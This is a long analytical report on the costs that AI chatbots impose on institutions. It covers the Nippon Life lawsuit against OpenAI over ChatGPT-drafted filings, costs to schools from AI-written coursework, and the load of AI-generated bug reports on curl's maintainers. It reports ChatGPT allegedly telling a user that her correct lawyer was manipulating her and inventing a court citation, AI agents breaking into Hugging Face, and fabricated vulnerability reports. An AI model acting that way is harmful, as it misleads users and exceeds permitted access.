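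Accounts of the case give different numbers of filings because they count different things. Pierga's figure of 21 motions, eight notices and statements and one subpoena matches Nippon's list for the first lawsuit alone. For the second, Nippon lists 44 motions and similar papers and 14 requests for judicial notice, in which a party asks the judge to accept a fact without proof. One document appears in both groups, so the second lawsuit had 57 filings. The two lawsuits together had 87, not counting the motion to reopen or the complaints. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, gives over 60, perhaps by adding the 21 motions to the 44.

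Some of these filings were useless. When Nippon's lawyer had an accident and the judge gave him extra time, Dela Torre filed a motion demanding medical proof of his injuries. Dela Torre also filed a motion to question a senior Nippon executive in a case that had been closed for a year.

Nippon puts its costs at about $300,000, or roughly $3,400 per filing. It also wants $10 million in punitive damages and an order that would stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. As FindLaw points out, it has not named Dela Torre as a defendant. Nippon says she portrays herself as impoverished, so a judgment against her might be worth very little. (At one point the complaint refers to itself as a "Counterclaim", so Nippon's lawyers may have reused text from a claim against her in her own lawsuit.)

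### What Nippon has to prove

Nippon makes three claims under Illinois law. For interference with a contract, it must prove that a valid contract existed, that OpenAI knew of it and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it without justification, that she broke it as a result, and that Nippon suffered a loss. The contract's validity is the easiest of these to prove, because a judge has already held that the settlement is valid. Nippon says OpenAI knew about the settlement because Dela Torre had described it to ChatGPT. OpenAI's staff presumably never saw that conversation, so the court would have to treat what a user types into ChatGPT as something OpenAI knows. It is also doubtful that ChatGPT induced the breach, because Dela Torre had asked her lawyer about reopening the case before she asked ChatGPT. Nippon itself says ChatGPT "encouraged and reinforced" her desire to challenge the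 settlement.

Abuse of process requires an ulterior purpose and an improper use of the court's procedures. Nippon says that Dela Torre wanted revenge, and its examples of improper use include a subpoena with a five-day deadline in a closed case. Those allegations concern only her conduct, so to hold OpenAI liable, Nippon argues that anyone who knowingly helps with such an abuse is also liable. The four decisions it cites for this all come from courts outside Illinois. To be liable on this theory, OpenAI would have to have known both that she was filing and why.

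The claim of unlicensed practice of law doesn't depend on what OpenAI knew or intended. The Illinois General Assembly's *Attorney Act* bars anyone from practising law in the state without a licence, and Illinois courts have long counted drafting court papers and giving clients legal advice as practising law. Kalish thinks a friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law, and Pierga thinks a human adviser probably would have.

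It is less clear that Nippon can collect damages for it. The Act allows "actual damages" without specifying whose, but licensing laws exist mainly to protect people from incompetent advisers. Kalish quotes an 1841 decision in which the Illinois Supreme Court described the Act as protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Dela Torre received the advice, and Nippon was her opponent. A California case from October 2026 is much closer to the purpose of licensing laws, because the harm fell on the user herself. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that a dead woman's parents accuse ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication.

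Illinois also has a law that seems to fit OpenAI better, a 1917 act that makes it unlawful for a corporation to provide legal services or advice. Kalish calls it the obvious statute for a company that allegedly advises customers through a chatbot. Nippon didn't plead it and relied instead on the Attorney Act, which dates from the mid-1800s and was meant for unlicensed individuals. This gave OpenAI room to argue that ChatGPT is not a person. OpenAI is certainly a corporation, so under the 1917 law the court would have had to decide only whether it had supplied legal services or advice. Nippon may have avoided that law because it exempts non-profit corporations, and one of the two defendants is the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. But the exemption wouldn't obviously protect the for-profit company that operates ChatGPT.

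An order for OpenAI to stop practising law in Illinois would affect many people besides Dela Torre. ChatGPT would probably have to refuse to discuss users' own legal cases, even with a tenant or debtor who can't afford a lawyer.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case in May 2026. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that the company argued ChatGPT isn't a person and has no legal knowledge or skill to apply. OpenAI said Dela Torre had the right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, that she was responsible for her arguments, and that the judge in her case had to decide whether they were appropriate. It said users agree not to treat the chatbot's output as a substitute for professional advice. It also argued that the claims of interference and abuse of process require knowledge and intent, which software that predicts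 the next word can't have.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency because it also praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice. But a tool can be useful without knowing anything. Litigants have long relied on books of legal forms, and nobody thinks that a form book practises law. The comparison with ChatGPT fails, however, because a form book can't read a lawyer's letter and tell the client that the lawyer is manipulating her.

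Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, and a company can have knowledge and intent whether or not ChatGPT can. If ChatGPT is a tool, OpenAI is responsible for it, as the maker of any other product would be. Nippon also alleged that OpenAI knew of Dela Torre's chats through its monitoring systems. If courts accepted that argument, developers would have a reason to monitor less. Nippon later pointed out that OpenAI had described the AI agents that broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026 as "hyperfocused" on a goal. That description is some evidence that OpenAI's models do more than predict words, but it reveals little about what ChatGPT was doing when it drafted motions in early 2025.

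The case was still pending when Kalish wrote in October 2026, and no ruling had been reported by early December. In ruling on OpenAI's motion, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. If the motion fails, Nippon will still have to prove its case.

Some lawyers think Nippon should have relied mainly on product liability, which doesn't require proof of what OpenAI knew or wanted. Eran Kahana, in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, argues that OpenAI sold a legal adviser without building in any limits, and that a ban in its terms of service is only a disclaimer. Kahana dates that ban to October 2024, while Nippon dates it to 29 October 2025. Dela Torre began using ChatGPT for her case in January 2025, so she was breaking the terms from the start if Kahana's date is right, but Nippon's date would put the ban almost ten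 months after she began.

According to Daily Journal's *Who's liable when ChatGPT gives bad legal advice*, a court would then ask whether OpenAI had designed the product badly, given too little warning or marketed it in a way that led people to rely on its legal analysis. However, American courts generally reject product liability claims for purely financial losses, which include legal fees and almost all the costs that AI imposes on schools and journals.

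### The court that read the filings

Nippon's legal fees are a private company's loss. The institutional cost in this case is the time that judges and clerks spent on the 87 documents, and nobody is suing to recover it. If Nippon won everything it asks for, the court would receive nothing. Even the civil penalty under the Attorney Act, at most $5,000, would go to the Illinois Equal Justice Foundation.

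A court could hardly sue on its own behalf, since it would need another court to hear the case. The law also tends to leave the cost of public services to taxpayers. Partly for this reason, the Illinois Supreme Court in 2004 rejected Chicago's attempt to recover policing and emergency medical costs from the gun industry, though states had recovered some of their health costs from tobacco companies. Courts can punish the unlicensed practice of law as contempt, but that doesn't compensate them for their clerks' time.

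A school district or a journal's publisher can sue in its own name, but it would first need standing, the right to bring a claim. In American federal courts, standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Staff time spent on AI-written work might count as such an injury. The district or publisher would then have to show which company's model was involved.

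Nippon Life has unusually good evidence on that point. Dela Torre's filings share ChatGPT's phrasing and layout, including a scales-of-justice icon beside some of the headings. One filing cites a 2013 decision that doesn't exist, and when Nippon Life asked ChatGPT about it, the chatbot produced the same citation. Dela Torre also told the court that ChatGPT was a tool for people like her. Nippon Life paraphrases her conversations with the chatbot without quoting any logs, but it could demand the logs from OpenAI if the case continues.

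A teacher with a suspicious essay usually has only the style to go on. Even a reliable AI detector wouldn't establish which company's model had written it. Courts have sometimes allowed claims despite this kind of problem. In 1980 the California Supreme Court let a woman whose mother had taken the drug DES sue several manufacturers, each liable according to its market share, because she couldn't identify the one that had made the pills. But everyone agreed that one of the manufacturers had made them, whereas a student may have written a suspicious essay without any AI.

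### Causation and small losses

Like some of the filers in the previous section, Dela Torre might have filed something without ChatGPT, since she wanted to reopen her case before she consulted it. Nippon claims only that she couldn't have filed "at the same volume and frequency", given her lack of legal experience and the trouble with her hands. If she would have written a third of the 87 filings without ChatGPT, and each cost Nippon the same to answer, then ChatGPT caused $200,000 of the $300,000 loss.

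A court can settle this for one person by reading her chats and questioning her under oath. But a school district with 20,000 suspicious essays would need 20,000 such inquiries, unless a judge accepted a statistical estimate.

The loss must also be large enough to justify a lawsuit. If *p* is the chance of winning, *L* the damages and *C* the plaintiff's own legal costs, suing for money makes sense only when

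*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose Nippon has a 40% chance of winning its $300,000. The claim is then worth $120,000, and taking OpenAI to trial could easily cost more. The punitive damages may make the suit worthwhile, because even a 2% chance of $10 million adds $200,000.

By comparison, a two-hour investigation of one essay by a teacher earning $40 an hour costs the school $80. No school would sue over that, even if it were certain to win. Investigating the 20,000 essays would cost $1.6 million, which is worth suing over, but proving where each one came from would use up much of the money.

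### Dividing the bill

OpenAI both trained the model that Dela Torre used and ran the chatbot, so Nippon didn't have to choose between suing the developer and suing the deployer. If she had used a legal drafting app that another company had built on OpenAI's model, a court might have had to divide the loss among her, that company and OpenAI. Suppose the court found the user 50% responsible for a $300,000 loss, the deployer 30% and the developer 20%, and the user had no money. If each party owed only its own share, the deployer and developer would pay the plaintiff a total of $150,000.

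Under joint and several liability, the plaintiff can collect the whole $300,000 from any of them. The developer, probably the richest, might then have to pay all of it despite being only 20% at fault, and recover what it can from the deployer. Nippon calls OpenAI a "joint tortfeasor" in the abuse of process, which suggests this rule would apply. Developers would then have to cover the shares of users who can't pay.

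Contracts can shift some of this cost. A developer can require its deployers to cover any damages the developer has to pay, and large developers are well placed to insist on this. But Nippon never agreed to OpenAI's terms, so those terms can't take away its right to sue.

The user's share should probably be large in a case like this. Dela Torre chose to file each document, and in January 2026 the federal appeals court for Illinois wrote that people without lawyers must still "shoulder responsibility" for accurate filings, as Pierga reports. Perhaps her judges could also have limited the damage, for instance by requiring a lawyer's signature, as an order in Florida did.

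The first conversation is the strongest part of the case against OpenAI. Dela Torre's lawyer had given her correct advice, but ChatGPT allegedly told her that he was manipulating her. If it had told her that he was right, she might have dropped the matter and spared Nippon and the court the expense. OpenAI was in the best position to train the model to answer that way. A deployer that didn't check the invented citation would deserve more of the blame for it than the developer.

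### A New York bill

New York legislators have been considering a bill that would forbid chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue the companies that run them, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. In *Containment and Counsel*, a July 2026 podcast, the lawyers Forrest and Caravello link the issue to Senate bill S. 7263A.

Such a law would let only users sue. Dela Torre might have a claim against OpenAI for advice that led her to waste time and lose a good lawyer, but Nippon and the courts would have none. Even her claim would be uncertain, because Nippon does not allege that ChatGPT ever told her it was a lawyer.

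## Schools and universities: the cost of assessing work that AI can write

A school's costs are harder to add up than Nippon's legal bills for answering one opponent, because they are spread over thousands of pieces of student work and most never appear on an invoice. Teachers set essays and problem sets to make students practise and to find out what they have learned, and a chatbot that does the work defeats both purposes. Schools then spend money on detection software and supervised exams, and staff time on misconduct cases and new kinds of assessment. A good grade also becomes weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

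### What detection and exams cost

The best spending figures come from California, where journalists used public records requests to get universities' contracts. The Markup (2025) and its partner CalMatters found that 57 institutions had spent more than $15 million with Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism-detection software. The California State University system alone had spent $6 million since 2019. One college released 21 years of receipts, but most released only three to seven years.

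Only a small part of Cal State's Turnitin bill is a cost of AI. Turnitin was comparing students' essays with existing texts long before ChatGPT. According to CalMatters (2025), it charged Cal State over $1.1 million in 2025, including an extra $163,000 for AI detection. That extra charge was about 15% of the bill, or roughly 35 cents for each of the system's approximately 460,000 students. If AI developers had to refund the whole bill, most of the money would cover checks for copying from sources such as websites.

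The price also depends on how well a university bargains. The Markup found that Cal State pays more per student than the University of California at Berkeley, which pays more than the City University of New York. If developers refunded whatever universities spent on detection, Turnitin would have an incentive to raise its prices.

Supervised exams probably cost more than software, though universities rarely publish the figure. Suppose a course with 200 students replaces a take-home essay with a three-hour exam and hires five invigilators at $25 an hour. That costs $375, or just under $2 per student. At that rate, a university with 20,000 students who each sit eight such exams a year would spend $300,000, before paying for rooms or for students who need extra time.

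### Misconduct cases

Counts of AI cheating cases are much easier to find than counts of the staff hours spent on them. The Guardian's *Revealed*, an investigation from June 2025, asked 155 British universities for their records under the Freedom of Information Act, and 131 replied. They had confirmed almost 7,000 cases of cheating with AI in the academic year 2023–24. NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* (2025) reported a rate of 5.1 cases for every 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before.

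These numbers depend heavily on how hard each university looks for cheating. Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* is based on similar requests to the 24 research universities of the Russell Group. Queen Mary in London had 89 suspected cases in 2023–24, up from 10, and Glasgow had 130, up from 36, while some others reported only a handful. Students in Glasgow probably don't cheat that much more than students elsewhere.

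Confirmed cases are also a tiny part of students' AI use. In July 2026 Turnitin said that half of the student work it had assessed contained at least some AI writing, according to Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026). That figure comes from the company's own detector and includes work by students whose teachers allow AI. Surveys may understate cheating instead. Kapoor, writing for the University of California, describes a survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 American public universities, which appeared in *Science* in May 2026. It put the rate of cheating with AI at 9%, according to the philosopher Victor Kumar's *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here’s How to Save It* (2026), but the students answered in spring 2024, when chatbots wrote much worse essays. Kumar thinks the share must be higher now. Students may also underreport their own use.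 In a newer survey, only a minority admitted to uses such as having AI write their essays, but most said they knew other students who did, according to Whitford's *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do* (2026).

Misconduct panels were busy long before ChatGPT with students who copied from websites or bought essays from businesses known as essay mills. So only the increase in the panels' work is a cost of AI, and the increase may be small because many students seem to have switched from ordinary plagiarism to AI. In the Guardian's figures, confirmed cases of ordinary plagiarism fell from 19 to 15.2 per 1,000 students as AI cases rose, and early figures suggested a rate of about 8.5 the following year. The two kinds together came to 20.3 per 1,000 in 2023–24, compared with between 19 and 20.6 before that, depending on which earlier year the plagiarism figure of 19 belongs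 to.

An AI case may take longer, however, because the panel has no source to compare the essay with, as it would in a plagiarism case. At the Guardian's rates, a university with 20,000 students would have 70 more AI cases and 76 fewer plagiarism cases, if both changes happened over the same year. If every case took five hours of staff time, the university would save 30 hours. If plagiarism cases took five hours and AI cases took ten, it would need an extra 320 hours, which would cost $19,200 at $60 an hour. A bill for all 102 of its AI cases, at ten hours each, would be $61,200, more than three times that increase.

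Universities are also choosing methods that take more staff time. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), based on the procedures at all 140 British universities, found that they increasingly rely on students' admissions, signed declarations and vivas, in which a student has to explain the work aloud to an examiner. A viva is probably better evidence than a detector's score, but each one takes up an examiner's time.

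### Detectors and false accusations

 

Those vivas are partly a response to the weakness of detectors. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, however, describes how one professor ran Pangram, the detector that Shah and Levy used on federal complaints, on his students' coursework. Pangram flagged none of 278 pieces written before ChatGPT came out and 42% of a sample from autumn 2025. The next term, the professor told students that he was checking everything and gave zeros for AI-written work, and the share flagged fell to 6%.

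Zero false flags out of 278 is still compatible with a true error rate of about 1%. At that rate, a university that checks 100,000 honest essays a year would wrongly flag 1,000 of them. A student who hands in 40 honest essays during a degree would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup>), if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since a student whose natural style resembles a chatbot's will be flagged repeatedly.

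Detectors did worse in other tests. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had students write essays under supervision. Pangram classed 6.6% of the text from the group barred from using AI as AI-generated, although hardly anyone in that group seems to have used it. Turnitin's detector also underestimates AI use. Its score was consistently too low on essays in which AI had written 70% to 100% of the words, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*. Most universities' guidelines say that a score alone doesn't prove misconduct.

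In a survey by Quetext, a company that sells checking software, more than four in ten students said someone had suspected or accused them of using AI, and most of those said they hadn't used it for that assignment. Students who had used it also have a reason to deny it, but a majority of the educators surveyed either admitted wrongly suspecting a student or could not rule it out. The harm of a false accusation falls mostly on the student, who worries and waits weeks for a hearing, and no university's accounts include it.

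Some institutions have stopped using AI detectors, though not always because of their errors. The Markup reported that Cal Poly cancelled its Turnitin contract because too few of its teachers used the software to justify the price. San Francisco State lost AI detection in June 2024, when Turnitin turned a free trial into a paid extra (Alvarado, 2024, *Discontinuation of TurnItIn AI detection tool availability*). Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023 over accuracy, after calculating that a 1% error rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers a year.

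### What a grade is worth

AI can make grades less informative. In a hypothetical course, half the students know the subject well. Without AI, 80% of them and 20% of the others get an A, so an employer who sees an A can be 80% sure that the student knows the subject. With AI, 90% of the strong students and 50% of the others get an A, so the employer can be only 64% sure (0.9 / 1.4) and may have to set its own test.

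Two large studies of this effect have produced conflicting results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) used 507,076 enrolments in 319 courses at a Texas university from 2018 to 2025. He worked out from each course's 2022 syllabus how much of the work was writing or coding, then compared how grades changed after ChatGPT in courses with more and less of that work. The share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of writing and coding than in a course with none. The rise was concentrated in courses where homework counted for a lot of the grade, with no clear rise where it counted for little. This pattern is hard to explain if students had simply learned more.

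The 13-point rise applies to an extreme case, however. In the average course, only 24% of the tasks were writing or coding, which implies a rise of about three points. The actual share of A grades rose from 44% to 48%.

Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, studied 138,386 students at a public university in the Midwest and found no robust effect of AI availability on grades. The pandemic had pushed courses towards take-home work and lenient marking just before ChatGPT arrived, so they ran the analysis twice, once assuming those changes had vanished by 2023 and once assuming they had lasted. The effect on grades was indistinguishable from zero in one version and small in the other, and they could rule out an average rise of more than 0.11 on a four-point scale. Students with better pre-college test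 scores still got better grades, to about the same degree as before ChatGPT.

The two results are closer than they look, since Chirikov's estimate for the extreme course is 0.12 points. Both suggest that university grades had become only slightly less informative by 2025. This may be partly because teachers were returning to supervised assessment, as Zumel Dumlao and colleagues also found. If so, universities have still borne a cost, in staff time and exam rooms rather than in less informative grades.

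The loss may be larger for work that can't be done in an exam room, such as a dissertation. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, ran a detector on nearly all American doctoral dissertations in science and engineering. They found AI writing in 29% of those filed in 2026, while fewer than 5% disclosed any use of AI. AI writing was more common among students from countries where English isn't the main language, so some of it is probably help with English rather than with the science.

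Here too, it matters what would have happened without AI. Grades don't become less informative when a student who used to buy essays gets them from a chatbot instead. Grades were also rising long before AI, and Chirikov notes that the share of A's at Harvard went from 24% in 2005 to 60.2% in 2025. Employers have responded to high grades by asking for higher ones. Futurism reported that the share of employers on the careers site Handshake requiring a grade average of at least 3.5 rose from 9% in 2020 to nearly 25%. But that comparison starts more than two years before ChatGPT, so AI can't be responsible for the whole increase.

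### How the design of a chatbot changes what students learn

If students learn less because a chatbot does their homework, that loss could be much bigger than any discussed so far. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in one of three ways and then took an exam without any help. One group used only their notes and textbook. Another also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had a tutoring version of the same model, GPT-4, whose instructions, written with teachers' help, made it give hints instead of answers.

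Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than pupils without AI, but 17% worse in the exam. Many had asked for the solutions, and they didn't notice that they were learning less. KQED reported that pupils with the tutoring version did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam as those without AI. Both versions used the same model, so the difference in exam results came from the product's design.

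Using an ordinary chatbot doesn't always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of them could use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, that half scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest (0.28 standard deviations), and a week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations). Most had asked the chatbot for explanations. Those who had it write the essay got excellent marks for it but had no advantage a week later, though there were only about seven of them.

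The results differ partly because the undergraduates had a fixed period and nothing to gain by finishing early, whereas a teenager at home can copy the answer and stop. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months as they took up AI at different times. Homework scores rose by 18% and the time spent on homework fell by 30%, but scores in closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Contractor and Reyes point out that the loss was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, and that AI users who spent as long on it as other pupils scored the same in exams. Nobody assigned the pupils to use AI, so some may have started because they were already losing interest in school, and The Decoder notes that they reported their own use. Still, the pattern fits the Turkish experiment well.

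Developers can reduce the harm, at least in principle. Contractor and Reyes list six experiments that steered learners towards better uses of the same AI tool, and later test scores rose in four of them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of a Google model tuned for teaching, with 165 British pupils. After a session with the model, pupils got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, against 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a written hint. But human tutors checked every message before it went out, the lead over human tutors could be due to chance, and the developer ran the trial. In a university course on mathematical proof, *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) found that an AI tutor improved students' homework but not their exam results.

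If one developer blocked its chatbot from doing homework, many pupils would switch to another that still did it. A general chatbot also can't easily distinguish a pupil's essay question from an office worker's request for a memo.

It is also debatable whether lost learning belongs in a charge for external costs, because the student who learns less chose to use the product. That is a good reason to exclude lost learning for adults, but a weaker one for a 13-year-old who doesn't notice the loss and whose school may have to teach the material again.

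### A one-time adjustment or a continuing harm

Pocket calculators once caused similar alarm. Schools eventually allowed them in some exams, banned them from others and changed what they taught, and nobody now asks calculator makers to cover the costs. If AI follows the same pattern, the main cost is a few years of rewriting courses.

There is some evidence for this view. Teachers in the Midwestern study were already moving away from take-home work, and the professor who used Pangram cut the flagged share from 42% to 6% in one term. But calculators stayed much the same after schools adapted to them, while AI keeps changing. Times Higher Education (2026) pointed out that tasks teachers had believed were AI-proof became much more vulnerable from September 2024, when models that reason at length appeared. A department that redesigned its coursework in 2023 may have had to do it again. In-person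 exams also work only if someone supervises them. One of Kumar's students sat at the back of a lecture hall during an in-class assessment and watched a crowd of others consult ChatGPT on their phones.

If the cost is a one-time adjustment, a single payment into a fund for schools would be a better way to recover it than a permanent tax on AI use, which would continue long after the courses had changed. The payment would compensate schools for money they had already spent, so it would not change developers' behaviour.

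At an interest rate of 5%, a continuing cost of $300,000 a year for exams, as in the earlier example, is equivalent to a single payment of $6 million. But the size of this cost doesn't justify a tax on each use. Once a university has decided to supervise its exams, the invigilators cost the same whether 5% or 95% of the students would have cheated. The marginal external cost of one more student using a chatbot is therefore close to zero, and so is the Pigouvian tax. A fixed annual contribution from developers would make more sense. Because it wouldn't rise with the number of cases, schools would still have a reason to adapt.

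Lost learning is different, because it grows with each piece of homework that a pupil hands over to AI. In the Chinese study, the full loss in entrance exams appeared only after about two years. If a per-use charge makes sense anywhere in education, it is probably for lost learning, with a lower rate for products that teach instead of giving answers. Someone would have to run trials like the Turkish one to identify those products.

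### What developers already give

Developers already give schools and students a lot. In spring 2025 OpenAI made its paid ChatGPT plan free for American and Canadian college students until the end of May, which covered most final exams, and Google later offered students a free year of its own paid plan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also added study modes that year, which students can switch off. In these modes the chatbot asks questions and gives hints, similar to the Turkish tutoring version.

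Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic also put up $23 million for the National Academy for AI Instruction, which they founded in July 2025 with the American Federation of Teachers, a large union. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years. The $23 million comes to less than $60 per teacher, which is less than the cost of the two-hour investigation of a single essay in the previous section's example.

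Critics see all this as a way to build a market. Students who get used to one company's chatbot may pay for it later, and teachers trained with its tools are likely to bring them into class. The training may still be useful, and a union can reasonably prefer to have a say in it. But compensation would go to whoever bears the cost and rise with the harm, whereas developers decide how much to give and in what form, and much of what they give is access to their own products. Study modes come closest to addressing the harm itself, but the pupils who most need them are the least likely to leave them on.

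Some universities also buy AI developers' products. In 2025, Cal State paid an extra $163,000 for AI detection and agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT for its students and staff. Per year, the ChatGPT deal costs about seventy times what Cal State spent on AI detection. Choosing to buy the product also weakens any claim Cal State might make against OpenAI.

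## Checking work: software maintainers, journals and publishers facing AI submissions

Unlike universities, which can move exams into a supervised room, software projects and scientific journals have to accept work from strangers. Until recently, the effort of preparing a submission gave them some protection. Finding a security flaw could take days of reading code and a paper could take months, so few people went to the trouble without something worth sending. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) describes how arXiv, a free online archive where scientists post papers without waiting for peer review, relied on the practical limit on how many papers one person could write. Its volunteer moderators restricted only the few people who went far beyond that limit. AI has loosened the limit for authors, but moderators still have to look at every paper. Much the same happened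 to courts when complaints began to take little effort to draft.

### How effort kept bad submissions out

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 submissions a year, of which 30 are good, and spends two hours on each. That takes 200 hours, or just under seven hours for every good submission. With AI, the reviewer receives 400, of which 40 are good. Reading them all takes 800 hours, or 20 hours for every good one. The 300 additional submissions include only 10 good ones, so the reviewer spends 60 hours for each additional good submission.

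If the reviewer still has only 200 hours, they can read just 100 of the 400 submissions. If they pick at random, they will find about 10 good ones instead of 30, even though authors are producing more good work than before.

A little algebra explains why effort worked as a screen. Say a project pays a reward *R* for a valid report, a report costs its sender *e* in effort, and *p* is the chance that it is valid. Sending it pays only if

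*p* × *R* > *e*.

If a report takes $100 worth of effort and the reward is $500, it is worth sending only if the chance of being right is better than 20%. If AI cuts the effort to $1, a chance of just over 0.2% is enough. Few people calculate this, but anyone who sends out hundreds of reports hoping that one will pay is following the same logic.

### curl's bug bounty

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, used to run a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. Stenberg wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that the project was getting three or four reports a week. Seven experienced maintainers (the people who look after the code) shared the work. Assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved more than one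 of them, and they dismissed most reports.

During 2025, a growing share of the reports curl received described vulnerabilities that AI had made up. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) shows one that described a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. The share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities fell from over 15% to below 5%. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, and the year's total had already reached 20.

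Before curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January, Stenberg tried milder remedies. LWN reports that he made people declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Ending payment reduces *R* in the formula above to whatever a sender values besides money, such as public credit for the find.

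The invented reports did stop, but probably largely because AI models improved, and the number of reports kept growing. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* summarises Stenberg's account from April 2026, when volume had doubled again and the confirmed share was back at about 15% to 16%. By October he was objecting to the word "slop". In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the project had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all made with some AI help, and that they were typically accurate but far too long.

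Accurate reports turned out to take more work than false ones. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about an invented function, but a real bug needs an assessment, a patch, a search for the version that introduced it and often a public advisory. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He already worked about 50 hours a week on curl, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. In one stretch of October, about ten reports arrived every day, as Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

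Nobody has published the total cost of checking AI submissions, but curl's can be roughly estimated. If each of its 400 reports a year takes six hours to check, curl needs 2,400 hours of expert time, well over one full-time job. At $80 an hour, that is $192,000 a year. The six hours and the $80 are guesses, and Stenberg's "hours to days" would allow a much higher figure.

Since 26 October, the curl project has handled all but the most serious security flaws in public so that outsiders can help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributed this change entirely to the "avalanche" of reports. It shifts some of the burden to curl's users, because attackers can now read about a minor flaw before any user has the fix.

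### When the reports are right

In November an AI developer became one of the largest reporters of flaws in curl. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers important open-source projects (those whose code anyone may read and reuse) a free service called OSS Scanner that searches their code for flaws. Curl signed up, and the first email reported 45 vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) says the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it described.

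Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified what they claimed to. Two weeks later, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed. Stenberg noted that they were mostly problems no user had ever run into, and said curl might reconsider taking part.

By this report's definition, those 45 reports were not an institutional cost, because curl had asked for them. But Stenberg thinks other people with similar tools would soon have reported the same flaws, and curl never asked for those people's reports. AI-assisted reports also have benefits, and a charge would have done harm if it had prevented one from September. An Anthropic employee using the scanner had found one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time, which in rare conditions could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine.

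Other projects face the same backlog. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used the company's strongest models to find flaws in widely used software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source code. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count of that ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. In early November, 217 flaws were marked as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries, and the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

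Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure on its own dashboard, 629 fixes for 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects, but that still leaves nearly nine in ten unfixed. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two sets of figures and found VulnCheck's criticism only partly justified, since companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also use the models on their own software and their fixes don't appear in the ledger. Many of the reports were also only weeks old. The backlog is partly a result of AI becoming very good at finding existing flaws.

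The more important question for a charge is who does the checking. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to review findings before it reports them, and the firms judged 94.2% of the 6,376 they had reviewed to be real. But Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that human review could not keep up with more than 29,000 candidates. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws had gone to maintainers without that outside check. Some maintainers, including curl's, had asked for this, but volunteers now do some of the checking that Anthropic used to pay for.

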